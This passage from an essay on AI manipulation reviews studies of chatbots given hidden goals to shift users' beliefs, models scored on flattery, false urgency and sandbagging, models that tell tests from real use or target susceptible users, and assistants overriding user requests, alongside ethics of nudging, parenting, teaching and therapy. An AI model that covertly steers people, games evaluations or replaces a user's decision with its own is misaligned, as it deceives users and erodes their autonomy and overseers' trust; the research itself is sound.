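*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem et al., 2026) introduced PUPPET, a classification of manipulative tactics and a dataset of 1,035 conversations between people and a chatbot. Participants in the United States and Britain chose an everyday question, such as whether to put more time into their career or their quality of life. They rated a related statement, such as "Overworking can improve life outcomes", from 0 to 100, exchanged 5 to 10 messages with GPT-4o, and rated the statement again.

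The researchers randomly assigned participants to six conditions. In four, the chatbot had a hidden goal and a set of manipulative tactics. These four conditions differed in whether the goal was beneficial or harmful, such as making the user more dependent, and in whether the chatbot used the participant's personal profile. The other two conditions had no hidden goal. A harmful goal roughly doubled the odds that a participant's belief would shift in the harmful direction.

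Participants' ratings moved by 15.7 points on average, counting movements in either direction. This figure overstates the effect of manipulation because it includes the conditions without a hidden goal, and because people rarely put a slider in exactly the same place twice.

Shen and colleagues then ran existing methods for detecting manipulation on the transcripts. Of nine scores, only a general rating of persuasiveness was significantly related to how far participants' beliefs moved, and the correlation was just 0.14. A low manipulation score is therefore poor evidence that a chatbot had little influence. The detectors may still be useful, since a manipulative message can be objectionable even if it fails to persuade.

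Language models that tried to predict each person's change did better, with correlations of 0.38 to 0.46 when they had no personal information. Shen and colleagues call this moderate ability, but the errors were still large. The best model missed by 14.3 points on average and the worst by 16.6, while always predicting no change would have given an average error of 15.7.

In *CogManip*, Yue, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested how AI models behave instead of how people respond. They wrote 1,000 scenarios in five areas, including consumer advice, emotional support and life planning, and ran them on 13 models. Each model talked for four turns with GPT-4o, which played a user who couldn't see the objective the model had been given. Another copy of GPT-4o read the conversation and the model's written reasoning, and scored the model from 0 to 10 on 15 strategies, including flattery, false urgency,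 invented facts and encouraging dependence.

Four models averaged more than 30 out of a possible 150 points: Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2. More capable models tended to score higher, but GPT-5.4 was an exception, which suggests that a more capable model need not be more manipulative. No model flatly denied facts in any of the 13,000 conversations. The models relied more on flattering feedback and concealed tactics.

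Yue and colleagues also measured how well the simulated user kept its own judgment. This fell steeply as manipulation scores rose, with a correlation of about −0.89 across averages for each model and area. The correlation is weak evidence about people, because a language model played the user. One of the 15 strategies, strategic sandbagging, was associated with greater resistance, so a total score may combine behaviours with different effects. Human annotators scored 1,680 of the conversations, but they also judged text, not changes in anyone's beliefs.

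### Showing people the tactics

A warning might help users even in the middle of a conversation. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) presents DISARM, a chat interface that labels manipulative replies. After the chatbot's third reply, a notice warns the user that the chatbot may be manipulative. From then on, each reply that uses a manipulative tactic gets a small tag identifying it as emotional, cognitive or social pressure. When the user clicks on the reply, DISARM highlights the relevant words, explains the tactic and shows the hidden goal it may serve.

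In the experiment, 488 people sought advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden goal, and 238 of them used a tool called DISARM. Beliefs shifted toward the chatbot's goal by 15.3 points without the tool and 3.3 points with it, a reduction of 78%. The researchers had steered participants toward statements the participants initially rated low, so some of the rise in both groups may reflect low ratings drifting back toward the average. That drift would affect both groups alike, so it can't explain the difference between them.

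People who saw the labels also trusted the chatbot's intentions less, rating them 3.5 out of 7 compared with 5.0. Yet about 40% of their messages showed no resistance, and fewer than 5% challenged the chatbot's motives. When they did resist, they mostly argued with its claims or asked for something different. Smith and colleagues worry that such a tool could make people feel safe enough to keep talking to a system they should leave.

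The result is impressive, but it depends on information that users of real products wouldn't have. Before each reply, the chatbot chose a tactic and a goal, and DISARM received this plan. Alice's chatbot may have no such plan to disclose. When Smith and colleagues tried to identify tactics from the text alone, two human annotators agreed only moderately on 100 replies (*κ* between 0.35 and 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). A language model barely agreed with them (*κ* between 0.01 and 0.11).

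The experiment also had no group that received similar warnings about an honest adviser, so it does not show whether people learned to recognise manipulation or discounted any advice that came with a warning. If they discounted any such advice, warnings could also lead people to dismiss good advice they need.

### Slow influence and systems that pass

These tests probably wouldn't catch what happened to Alice. PUPPET and DISARM measured beliefs immediately after one conversation, and CogManip's conversations lasted four turns. PUPPET's belief changes had a standard deviation of about 22 points, so with 500 people in each of two groups, researchers would struggle to distinguish a difference of less than about 2.7 points from chance. A chatbot that moved people by one point per conversation could therefore pass, yet move them 20 points over twenty conversations if the effects added up. They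 might not, since people often drift back after being persuaded, but a chatbot that returned to the subject every evening could counteract the drift.

What a test measures matters as well as how long it runs. Shen and Smith measured belief in particular statements, which can miss a change in preferences. Alice could give the same answers about her savings and job prospects in the first week and the third, but care much less about leaving by the third.

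Yang (2026), in *When History Overrides Intent*, studied one way a long history can shape what people do. An assistant that remembers its user may override their current request because of its impression of them from the past. In public reports Yang collected, one assistant called a user's requests procrastination and refused to produce another image because the user had already announced several "final" attempts that day.

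Yang then ran an experiment with 360 people in which the instruction was to cancel something. When the assistant wrote a letter suspending it instead, 75.0% sent the letter, including 11 people who still said at the end that they wanted to cancel. Many of the others may have come to prefer suspension, so the 75.0% isn't a rate of manipulation. But the 11 carried out a decision they hadn't made. Alice's assistant could do the same by writing a polite request for leave when she asks for a resignation letter. A detector that looked for flattery, threats or false claims might find nothing wrong with that letter.

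A chatbot can also steer someone using only messages that are unobjectionable on their own. Mentioning a friend who regretted quitting is fine, and so is mentioning her again a week later. The problem is the pattern of what the chatbot mentions and leaves out, which someone who checks one reply at a time won't see. A model can also pass tests by manipulating only susceptible users. The model that Williams and colleagues trained on simulated users' ratings learned by itself to single out such users, yet its scores on public benchmarks barely changed. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so good behaviour in a four-turn scenario may not carry over to a user's fortieth conversation.

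A better test would follow the system's policy over time. Researchers could randomly assign consenting users to versions of a chatbot trained with different rewards, track the users' values as well as their beliefs, and compare what each version tells people in similar situations. If the version rewarded for longer conversations leaves out the contented friend more often than the version rewarded for informing people, the difference is evidence of steering, even if every sentence is true and no user complains.

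## What do nudging, teaching, therapy and parenting show about acceptable influence?

Alice's chatbot influenced her decision about her job mainly by choosing what to mention. Governments, parents, teachers and therapists also choose what to show people, sometimes to change what those people want, and most people accept much of this. Each role has its own rules about when such influence is acceptable, and the reasons for those rules help show which could apply to an AI assistant.

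### Better off, as judged by themselves

Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler made the case for nudging in *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron* (2003). They argued that because some influence on people's choices is unavoidable, whoever designs a choice should steer people toward what is good for them (the paternalism) while leaving them free to choose something else (the libertarianism).

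The best-known nudge is the default, which is what people get if they do nothing. Suppose an employer enrols all new staff in a pension plan and lets them leave by ticking a box. Staff who do nothing now save for retirement, but they are as free as before to choose not to save. If leaving took weeks of paperwork, the default would no longer be a nudge.

In *Nudge* (2008), Thaler and Sunstein wrote that the aim of nudging was to make people better off "as judged by themselves", which limits how far planners can impose their own idea of a good life. Sunstein's *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (2017) gives examples where this standard works well. Edna, a professor, has long meant to join her university's pension plan but never got round to it, so automatic enrolment gives her what she already wanted. Ted wishes he could stop smoking, and frightening pictures on cigarette packets help him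 do it.

Mary's case is harder because she has no settled view about health insurance. If she starts in the cheap Bronze plan, she prefers Bronze. If she starts in the more expensive Gold plan, which covers more, she prefers Gold. Either default leaves her better off by her own judgment, so a planner can't use the standard to choose between them. Jonathan, unlike Mary, started with a clear preference. He liked talking on his phone while driving until vivid warnings changed his mind, and now he can't imagine why anyone would do it. The warnings therefore meet the standard by his later judgment but not by his earlier one.

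Sunstein replies that the standard still rules out some nudges. Gretchen starts eating salads, and likes them, after her employer moves them to the front of the cafeteria. If she had disliked them, the nudge would have failed the standard. When several nudges pass it, Sunstein would look directly at which one improves people's welfare, or at what informed people pick when they have to choose for themselves. He concedes that this may not be entirely comforting, and recalls the end of Orwell's *1984*, where the hero has learned to love Big Brother.

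The standard rules out less as the influence gets stronger. Rearranging a cafeteria won't make people enjoy food they find disgusting, so asking them afterwards is a real test. An assistant that could talk people into liking almost anything would pass that test with almost any menu, because it could change their tastes to match.

Sugden (2017), in a reply with the same title, argues that *Nudge* switches between two readings of the standard and would have been less persuasive if it had kept to either. On one reading, nudges help people who know they have a self-control problem. Sugden thinks few people would admit to having one, but 70% did when Sunstein surveyed about 200 people online. That is decent evidence that Ted is not unusual, though people can admit a weakness without wanting an employer or a government to correct it.

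On the other reading, nudges satisfy "latent" preferences, meaning what people would choose if they made no errors. Sugden calls this idea psychologically ungrounded in a passage quoted in Collins's *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences*. Hausman similarly argues in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges* that if behavioural economists are right that people have no stable ranking of their options, removing their errors would not reveal one. This seems right about Mary, but not about Edna, who knew what she wanted.

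### Control and publicity

Some critics, including Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch, object to nudges even when they leave people better off. In a 2010 essay, which Collins (2018) quotes at length in *Do nudges diminish autonomy?*, they distinguish freedom, which depends on the options a person has, from autonomy, which they define as control over one's own evaluations and deliberation. An employer who offers a pension plan adds an option, but setting the default to take advantage of employees' inertia reduces their control over how they decide without changing their options.

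Hausman and Welch think hidden influence can be worse than open coercion. They imagine a government that gets people to brush their teeth by flashing "Brush your teeth!" on television too briefly for anyone to notice. A driver who wears a seat belt to avoid a fine has at least weighed the fine and made a decision, which these viewers haven't. The government could also use the same technique for any other purpose it liked.

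They don't condemn all nudges. They say that shaping people's choices must be permissible when nobody can avoid doing it, and that some measures improve people's deliberation without favouring an option. A cooling-off period gives a buyer time to reconsider, and a form with no default makes people choose for themselves. They accept that persuasion may succeed because of a warm smile rather than a sound argument. But they see a large difference between trying to give someone reasons and trying to exploit their inattention, even if no attempt is purely one or the other.

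Schmidt's *Power to nudge* sets out another objection to nudges, that people tend not to notice them, so individuals and democracies find them harder to control and a government that relies on them gains unchecked power. Taxes and bans, by contrast, are visible, so voters can argue about them.

Thaler and Sunstein propose a publicity principle, taken from John Rawls, that a government should not adopt any policy it would be unable or unwilling to defend openly to its citizens. This rules out a good deal, but a government could still announce and defend a programme of subliminal messages without viewers being able to spot any individual message. Bovens (2008), in *The Ethics of Nudge*, therefore also requires that "everyone can unmask the manipulation if they wish to do so". Bovens suspected that nudges "work best in the dark", in which case disclosing them would make them less effective.

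Telling people about a nudge does not seem to weaken it, at least for defaults. In *Comparing transparent and covert nudges*, Bruns, Fillon and colleagues (2025) pooled 117 comparisons from 23 publications in which some participants received a message disclosing the nudge. Disclosure did not weaken the effect on behaviour, and on average the disclosed nudges worked better, but this improvement disappeared when they looked only at experiments that also had a group without any nudge. 88% of the comparisons involved defaults, nearly all of them online or in a laboratory. A default can still work when disclosed because people may read it as a recommendation or not mind it, whereas flattery might stop working if people were told it was flattery.

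### How well nudges work

Mertens and colleagues (2022) pooled 447 effects from 212 publications and found that nudges changed behaviour by 0.43 standard deviations on average. But studies that find an effect are more likely to be published, so published effects tend to be too large. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) corrected for this and found an average of 0.04, with a 95% credible interval from 0 to 0.14. The corrected average was zero for nudges that provide information and 0.12 for nudges that change the structure of the choice, including defaults. The interval for the second group ran from 0 to 0.43, so it is unclear from these data whether those nudges work on average.

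Some nudges can work even if the average effect is near zero. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) points out that the corrections assume the true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve. About 91% of the published estimates are positive, so a curve centred near zero implies that many nudges backfired and went unpublished. But the published results would look much the same without any hidden failures if most nudges did very little and a few did a lot. Even on the bell-curve assumption, the model Maier and colleagues used implies an average effect of 0.26 among nudges that work in the intended direction.

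The effects of nudges vary widely. *Generalizability of choice architecture interventions* (Szaszi, Goldstein and colleagues, 2025) reports an estimate that 95% of effects lie between −0.92 and 1.08, and adds that nobody can yet reliably predict which nudges will succeed. In one study, patients who received a prescheduled colonoscopy appointment were less likely to attend than patients who had to book their own.

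DellaVigna and Linos (2020), in *RCTs to Scale*, largely avoided the problem of missing studies by obtaining records of every trial that two nudge units working with American governments ran from 2015 to mid-2019. They compared these with trials in academic journals, using only trials that measured whether people did something, such as getting vaccinated or paying a fine on time.

| | Academic journals | Government nudge units |
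| --- | --- | --- |
| Trials | 26 | 126 |
| Nudges tested | 74 | 243 |
| Participants | 505,337 | Over 23 million |
| Median number of people receiving a nudge | 484 | 10,006 |
| Average effect | 8.7 percentage points | 1.4 percentage points |

In the version published in 2022, DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication, made worse by small samples, and most of the rest to differences between the nudges. The government units mostly sent letters and emails and could rarely change a default, so 1.4 points probably understates what nudging can achieve. Even an effect of that size is worth having when a letter costs almost nothing, since 14,000 more people act for every million who receive one.

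These figures describe what people did and are weak evidence of whether anyone's preferences changed. *Emotion Beyond Bias* (Conti, Bortolotti and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which a nudge's success depended on whether people already wanted the option it favoured. If that holds generally, most successful nudges resemble Edna's enrolment more than Jonathan's warnings. People tolerate nudging partly because it is weak and mostly helps them do what they already meant to do. A system that talks to someone every evening and adapts to the replies may have a stronger influence, and may lead them towards things they didn't already want, so the record of nudging is poor evidence that its influence would be harmless.

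### What parents may pass on

Parents change values far more than any nudge does, and they do it without consent, since a small child can't give it. They can't avoid this, because a child learns what counts as rude, sacred or funny long before being able to judge any of it.

In *The Child's Right to an Open Future* (1980), the philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that children have some rights that adults must hold in trust for them. A six-year-old can't choose a career or a religion but will one day have the right to, and parents can violate that right in advance by closing off the options. Feinberg discussed a 1972 case in which the US Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after the eighth grade, at about fourteen. Parents who prepare a child for only one way of life make a choice that the child should have been able to make as an adult.

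A child's right to an open future is impossible to respect if taken literally. A child who practises the violin for three hours a day will not also become a gymnast, and one who tries everything for a month may never learn what it is like to be good at something. Claudia Mills made this objection in 2003, and it is a convincing argument against keeping as many of a child's options open as possible. Parents could still have a more modest duty to make sure that children can later question what they have learned and give it up.

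Feinberg also saw that parents can't decide how to raise a child just by asking what the grown child would approve of, because the upbringing helps form the adult who will judge it. This is Mary's problem extended to a whole life. Feinberg answered that children show temperaments and inclinations early, that parents can respond to these, and that the child's own part in the process grows with age.

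Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift set tighter limits in *Family Values* (2014). In their view, parents have authority over children because children need a close relationship with someone who looks after them, and because being that person is very valuable for the parent too. A father who loves football or goes to church may share this with his daughter, because a parent who hid everything he cared about would hardly be close to her. But the relationship doesn't give him the right to make her a copy of himself, and he has a duty to help her become someone who can make up her own mind.

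Many religious parents would reply that raising a child in the faith is an inseparable part of loving the child. That is a serious objection to where Brighouse and Swift draw the line. But it doesn't justify an AI company shaping its users, because the company has no comparable relationship with them. A chatbot may sound fond of Alice, and she may become fond of it, but neither gives the developer a parent's reasons for shaping her. Alice is also an adult, so the developer can ask her before trying to influence her.

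### What teachers may aim for

Philosophers disagree about whether schools should try to make pupils autonomous, partly because the law compels children to attend. Eamonn Callan argued in *Creating Citizens* (1997) that schools should protect children from growing up servile, unable to see their parents' way of life as something they might reject. William Galston (1995) had argued that a state that promotes autonomy takes sides against communities that value tradition or obedience.

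As a compromise, Brighouse suggested in 1998 that schools should teach the skills that autonomy requires, such as spotting a bad argument and understanding how people with other beliefs live, but should not press pupils to use those skills on their own upbringing. He called this autonomy-facilitating rather than autonomy-promoting education. The difference is real but hard to maintain in a classroom, because children who learn to spot bad arguments will probably apply that skill to what their parents teach them.

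Teachers also have to decide which questions to leave open. Robert Dearden and later Michael Hand proposed teaching a question as settled when the evidence and arguments clearly favour one answer, and as open when reasonable people can defend more than one. By this standard, a teacher can say that smoking causes cancer but should present several positions on whether eating meat is wrong.

This rule is useful for an assistant. Under it, Alice's assistant would tell her plainly what her diet is likely to do to her health and let her decide how much pleasure to give up for the sake of her health. The rule leaves open who decides which questions are settled. People can read and dispute a school's curriculum, but a company may decide this through thousands of training examples that nobody outside the company sees.

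### What therapists may change

Therapists influence adults who have agreed to it, which makes their role the closest to that of an AI assistant people confide in. Under the American Counseling Association's 2014 code of ethics, counsellors should be aware of their own values and avoid imposing them. The American Psychological Association's code requires therapists to explain the nature and likely course of treatment as early as possible, and to end it once it is clear that the client no longer needs it, is unlikely to benefit or is being harmed.

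Clients' values often move toward their therapist's. In 1955 David Rosenthal compared the moral values of 12 patients with those of their therapists before and after treatment. Patients who improved had moved toward their therapist's views on matters such as sex and authority, while those who did not improve tended to move away. The sample was too small to prove much, but later researchers found similar convergence often enough that the field came to recognise it as an ethical problem.

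Some of this convergence may be a goal of the treatment. A man who despised himself and now thinks he deserves to be treated decently has moved toward a value that nearly every therapist holds. It would be harder to defend him also adopting his therapist's views on marriage. Therapists may also mistake agreement for recovery, which would make the link between improvement and convergence look stronger than it is. A rule against imposing values does not stop them from spreading, because a therapist who never gives an opinion still decides which remarks to follow up, and clients notice. Developers who write a similar rule for a model should expect the same difficulty.

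Motivational interviewing tries to influence people by drawing on the values they already have. William Miller and Stephen Rollnick developed it for clients who have mixed feelings about changing, for example about drinking less. A counsellor using it with Alice would ask about her eating and listen without arguing, then ask what she would like to be different and how her present habits fit with what matters to her. When she mentioned a reason to change, the counsellor would repeat it back and invite her to say more, so that by the end Alice would have made most of the case for changing herself. Lundahl and colleagues (2010) pooled 119 studies and found that the method outperformed weak alternatives, such as a waiting list, by 0.28 standard deviations, but had no significant advantage over other specific treatments.

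The method is not neutral, because counsellors dwell more on the client's reasons for changing than on the reasons against. This is uncomfortably close to what Alice's chatbot did when it kept mentioning the friends who regretted quitting. Miller and Rollnick advise exploring both sides equally when the counsellor has no good reason to favour one outcome, as with a decision to have a child or donate a kidney. They also warn against steering clients when the counsellor has a personal stake in the result.

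Alice's chatbot did not follow either piece of advice. An adviser should stay balanced on a decision like whether to leave a secure job, and the chatbot's developer gained if Alice stayed unhappy at work and kept talking to it. If a counsellor were helping her eat better, emphasising one side would be easier to defend, because she had asked for that help.

### Could an AI assistant meet these conditions?

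Nudging, teaching, therapy and parenting differ in who may influence whom, but in all four the influencer has some authority and a purpose, someone can intervene, and the influence should stop at some point.

| Role | What authorises the influence | What it is for | Who can intervene | When it should stop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Government that nudges | Election, with an easy way to opt out | A publicly stated policy | Voters, courts and the press | When the person opts out |
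| Parent | Guardianship of someone who can't yet consent | The child's interests and the family relationship | Courts and child protection services | Gradually, as the child learns to decide |
| Teacher | The law and the parents' trust | The curriculum | Schools, parents and inspectors | When the student can continue alone |
| Therapist | The client's informed consent | The agreed goals of treatment | Licensing boards and courts | When the client no longer needs or benefits from it |

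An assistant can get a user's *consent* to deliberate influence. Before pushing Alice toward salad, it can ask whether she wants to be pushed, how hard, and what it should do if she changes her mind. Accepting the terms of service is not enough, just as walking into a clinic doesn't mean agreeing to a particular treatment. But users can't consent to influence that nobody knows about. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy when it released the flattering version of GPT-4o, so it couldn't have told users what they were agreeing to. Consent can therefore cover influence that developers intend and have measured, but the rest requires other safeguards.

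Children are a separate case, because their consent carries less weight and an AI company is not their guardian. Parents or schools could authorise a tutoring program to teach fractions and perhaps patience. They probably could not authorise a companion chatbot to shape a child's idea of friendship, because they would have no way to follow what it did.

Therapists and maths teachers have *a limited purpose* because their jobs are limited. A general-purpose assistant's job isn't, but each request can set limits. When Alice asks for help with a budget, her request covers facts about rent and savings, but not remarks about how her colleagues would cope without her. An assistant could stay within those limits fairly well in a single conversation. Over months it becomes harder, because an assistant that remembers Alice's worries about her career will bring them into conversations about dinner,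 and she may even want it to.

An assistant has one advantage over every human helper in *accountability*. Researchers can give a model the same case a thousand times with small variations, which nobody can do with a therapist, and can find a slant that no single user would notice. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI also publish rules for how their models should behave, which meets part of the publicity principle. Publishing rules doesn't meet Bovens's stricter version, since Alice still can't tell from a reply which friend the chatbot left out.

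With AI, nobody has the power to act on such tests. A client can complain to a board that can revoke a therapist's licence, and voters can remove a government. Alice can switch to another assistant, but only if she suspects something, and millions of people may be talking to the same model with the same slant. A therapist with odd views about marriage affects a few hundred clients in a career, and those clients have friends who see other therapists. The more users a model has, the stronger the case for outside inspection before release, because complaints will come too late for most of them.

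*Ending dependence* is the condition that fits AI assistants least easily. Parents, teachers and therapists succeed when people can manage without them, but it is fine to depend on some useful things, such as glasses, indefinitely. Alice could reasonably use an assistant to plan meals for the rest of her life. It would be worse if she could no longer decide without asking it whether to keep a job or whether an apology was sincere. The condition should therefore apply to her judgment about what matters, not to her use of the product.

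A therapist who charges by the session has a financial reason to neglect a client's independence, and so does a business that earns more when people keep talking to its AI assistant. The professions responded by making it a duty to end therapy when the client no longer needs it, and by giving outside bodies the power to enforce that duty. A comparable duty for assistants would require developers to find out whether people who had relied on an assistant for personal decisions could still make them alone, and to change the product if they couldn't.

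## Can AI help people form preferences of their own?

Developers could build an assistant to improve people's thinking from the start, instead of checking afterwards whether people can still decide alone. When Alice wonders whether to quit her job, the assistant would help her work out what she wants and leave the decision to her. Philosophers have proposed designs like this for years, and researchers have recently begun to test some of them.

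### Questions instead of verdicts

In *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, Lara and Deckers (2019) reject letting machines make people's moral decisions. They also criticise a milder proposal, in which the user ranks her values and the machine recommends whatever fits them best. The user never has to understand how her values led to the recommendation, or question the values themselves. If the machine stopped working, her decisions might be little better than before she had it.

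They propose a Socratic assistant instead, inspired by the philosopher who questioned people about their beliefs. The user gives her answer, the assistant tests her reasons, and then she makes the final decision. If Alice said she owed it to her colleagues to stay, the assistant might ask what she meant by "owed", what evidence she had that they couldn't cope, and whether she would expect the same of a friend. It could also tell her how other people have argued about such questions, and warn her when lack of sleep might be affecting her judgment.

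*ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) reports an experiment in which 1,269 people read advice for or against sacrificing one life to save five. The advice influenced their judgments whether or not it came with an argument.

Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, compare the two kinds of advisor to two ways of letting a friend know it is raining. You can tell her, and she has to trust you, or you can point at the window so she sees for herself. They argue that people who understand why something is wrong can also judge new cases, while people who only took someone's word for it may not be able to.

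Developers can't make an assistant Socratic just by having it end every reply with a question, because a question can work as an instruction. For example, "Are you sure you want to order steak instead of vegan pizza?" can amount to telling the user to order the pizza. An assistant can also be Socratic without asking questions, since a plain statement can make someone think if she treats it as something to test.

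### Turning a dialogue into a reward function

In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) used a reflective dialogue to build a separate reward function for each person. In their first study, 21 participants from the University of Waterloo judged whether a simulated farmer behaved respectfully while gathering apples near three others.

Each participant saw a few varied examples and explained their verdicts. A language model guessed which features they were relying on, such as whether the farmer stayed in its own orchard, and suggested others to consider. Participants said whether these mattered to them and could revise their earlier answers. They then judged the example for which the system's prediction was least certain. Finally, a language model used the whole conversation to predict that participant's verdicts on new examples.

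The method matched participants' own judgments with 68% accuracy, where guessing would score 50%. Without the reflective part of the dialogue, it scored 59%. In a second study, nine participants decided whom a driverless car should spare in an accident, and the method scored 65% with the reflective part and 53% without it.

A simple neural network trained on 30 of each person's verdicts scored 59% in the first study but 79% in the second, where participants agreed with one another more. The dialogue used only four examples per person in the first study and six in the second. The dialogue therefore seems most useful when people's standards differ and there are few examples.

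After the dialogue, participants gave the verdicts used for testing, and several said in interviews that the system's suggestions had changed how they defined respect. Blair and colleagues regard this as a benefit of reflection. But a system that suggests a standard and then predicts that the person will apply it will also look accurate, so the gain in accuracy doesn't show whether the dialogue uncovered people's values or supplied them. Researchers could find out by suggesting different standards to different people at random and checking whether their definitions followed the suggestions.

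### Values as what people pay attention to

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) tried to find the values behind people's slogans. They asked 500 Americans how a chatbot should respond to one of three contentious requests, including one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. A chatbot based on GPT-4 then interviewed each participant. If someone answered with a rule, the chatbot could ask what good thing the rule protects, when they had lived by it, or whom they admired for living by it.

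The chatbot turned the answers into a values card, which lists what the person pays attention to when making such a choice. Someone who began by citing the Bible might end up with a card about helping the girl find mentors with more life experience. The cards leave out purely practical considerations. For example, if you are choosing a restaurant to reconnect with an old friend, wanting a place where you can talk intimately reflects a value, but checking that it is open does not.

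Participants then read short stories in which a fictional person moved from one value to another, and judged whether the person had become wiser. "Wiser" means that the new value clarifies what really mattered about the old one, or balances it against something else that matters. When a majority said yes, the researchers drew an arrow between the two values for that kind of situation. The resulting *moral graph* had 85 values and 100 arrows.

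The study used PageRank, an algorithm that ranks web pages by their links, to find the wisest values. A value scored well if people judged it wiser than other high-scoring values. "Informed autonomy" was the value most often expressed by women who had considered an abortion. As more people took part, it rose to the top under PageRank but slipped slightly in a simple count of votes. When participants saw where their own value ranked, 89% thought its position was fair.

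GPT-4 wrote the stories so that each change would look like a gain in wisdom, and Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people. They found only one small cycle in the graph, which they take as a sign of coherence, but a consistent bias in the stories could also produce a coherent graph. A better test would show some participants an equally convincing story for the opposite change. The researchers had not yet trained a model on the graph, so the study doesn't show how an assistant based on it would behave.

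*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) includes the moral graph among what it calls thick models of value. It repeats the objection that preferences don't show people's reasons, and adds that principles written as plain text are too vague. For example, "Be helpful" does not settle whether an assistant should give a student the answers to a take-home exam. A thick model adds rules about what can count as a value, how values relate to people's lives and practices, and what would make a new value an improvement on an old one, but it leaves people free to decide which values to hold.

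If a user asked for help with healthy living, an assistant with such a model might find out whether she wants energy and enjoyment or the best possible test results. It would then avoid plans that served this goal at the expense of other things she values.

Edelman and colleagues say the approach is still mostly theoretical. They warn that existing systems can treat a user's acceptance of their suggestions as proof of the user's values. A values card doesn't obviously solve this, since a chatbot writes the card and the user approves it. Edelman and colleagues leave open how to tell moral help from subtle manipulation.

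Showing people what a system has inferred about them at least lets them object. *AI and My Values* (2026) showed participants the values an AI had inferred from their chats. When these differed from how participants described themselves, the researchers asked whether the AI had found a blind spot or made a mistake. Neither the person nor the AI can settle that alone, because people do have blind spots and an AI can convincingly describe one that doesn't exist.

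### Does guided reflection change people's minds?

*Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent experiment on this question. The researchers asked 1,173 Americans for their opinion on one of three policies, such as police use of live facial recognition. For the next seven minutes, some participants talked to a chatbot that asked about their view, what they knew, what they were assuming, and how an opponent might reason. Others answered similar questions in writing, and the rest watched an unrelated video. Everyone then discussed the policy in groups of three without AI.

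| Activity before the discussion | Changed their rating of the policy | Switched between for, neutral and against |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Questions from the chatbot | 30.1% | 13.8% |
| Written questions | 23.0% | 7.4% |
| Unrelated video | 17.4% | 6.4% |

After the discussion, the three groups had changed their opinions by about the same amount overall. The chatbot seems to have prompted people to reconsider earlier, but not more.

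It also improved the discussions. On a scale that measures how much people give reasons, respect others and seek agreement, discussions scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than with the video and 0.27 higher than with the written questions. Almost all of the benefit came from groups whose members disagreed at the start. The written questions did not detectably improve the discussions, and they left people with slightly more extreme opinions than the video did. Li and colleagues connect this with the theory that people who reason alone mostly collect arguments for what they already believe.

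The same language model asked the questions and scored the discussions, so some of the improvement may reflect a style that this model scores highly. Li and colleagues compared its scores with another model's and checked a sample of 108 messages by hand, and the scoring looked reliable. They did not test whether a delay before deciding helps, or whether people were more satisfied with their opinions weeks later. For a decision like Alice's, those results would matter more than the quality of a group chat.

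### Questions can steer too

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 53 people rate the immorality of eight acts, such as a manager promoting an incompetent relative. Participants discussed four of the acts with a chatbot that posed as a neutral ethics coach but had secret instructions to change their ratings. Its questions and comparisons made mild judgments stricter and severe ones more lenient.

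On a nine-point scale, the mild ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4 on average, and the severe ones fell from 7.5 to 7.0. Both shifts were still there two weeks later. Participants found this chatbot no less likable or convincing than one that chatted about other topics, which is indirect evidence that they didn't notice the pressure.

The chatbot always pushed ratings toward the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway. High and low ratings of acts that participants had not discussed with it barely moved at first, so the immediate effect looks real. But the high ratings of those undiscussed acts had fallen by the two-week follow-up, which makes it harder to say how much of the lasting leniency came from the chatbot.

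Alice would find it hard to tell this coach from the chatbot that Li and colleagues built, because both are polite, brief and apparently neutral, and she can't see the instructions that make them different. Lara and Deckers sensibly want algorithms that prevent bias toward particular values, but an assistant, like a therapist, can favour one side just by choosing which of Alice's beliefs to question.

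Outsiders can test an assistant for slant by having it talk to pairs of users who differ only in which option they favour, and checking whether it questions both equally hard. Li and colleagues found that opinions moved in the same direction whether or not people had talked to the study's chatbot, which is some evidence that the chatbot had no general slant.

### Flattery, lost skills and people who would rather not reflect

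An AI that questions people fairly may still lose users to one that flatters them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants were more willing to return to an AI that affirmed them. Landes and colleagues observe that people find it uncomfortable, even infuriating, to have their inconsistencies pointed out, so developers who trained a Socratic assistant on users' immediate ratings would probably teach it to question users less. Participants in Li and colleagues' study earned $20 an hour, so the study doesn't show how many people would choose to be questioned.

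Relying on the assistant might also weaken the skill it is supposed to support. Landes and colleagues compare this to drivers who depend on satellite navigation and lose their sense of direction, but they reply that an assistant that asks questions leaves the reasoning to the user. That answers part of the worry, but knowing what to ask is also a skill, and Alice could lose it if she always waited for the assistant's next question. A good teacher gives fewer hints as a student improves, and an assistant could do the same by asking Alice what she thinks she has overlooked before pointing it out.

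Some people don't want to reflect, often with good reason. Few people need to examine how they take their coffee, and someone who has already thought hard about leaving a job may only want help with the resignation letter. An assistant that insisted on more reflection would be nagging. The case for persisting is stronger on moral questions. Landes and colleagues cite the philosopher Fileva's argument that people owe it to their community to use their own moral judgment, because otherwise they rely on everyone else to notice when an authority is wrong. But this is a duty for people to take up themselves, and it doesn't give a company the right to enforce it. For most decisions, it seems right for an assistant to offer help with reflection and accept a refusal.

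### What would count as success?

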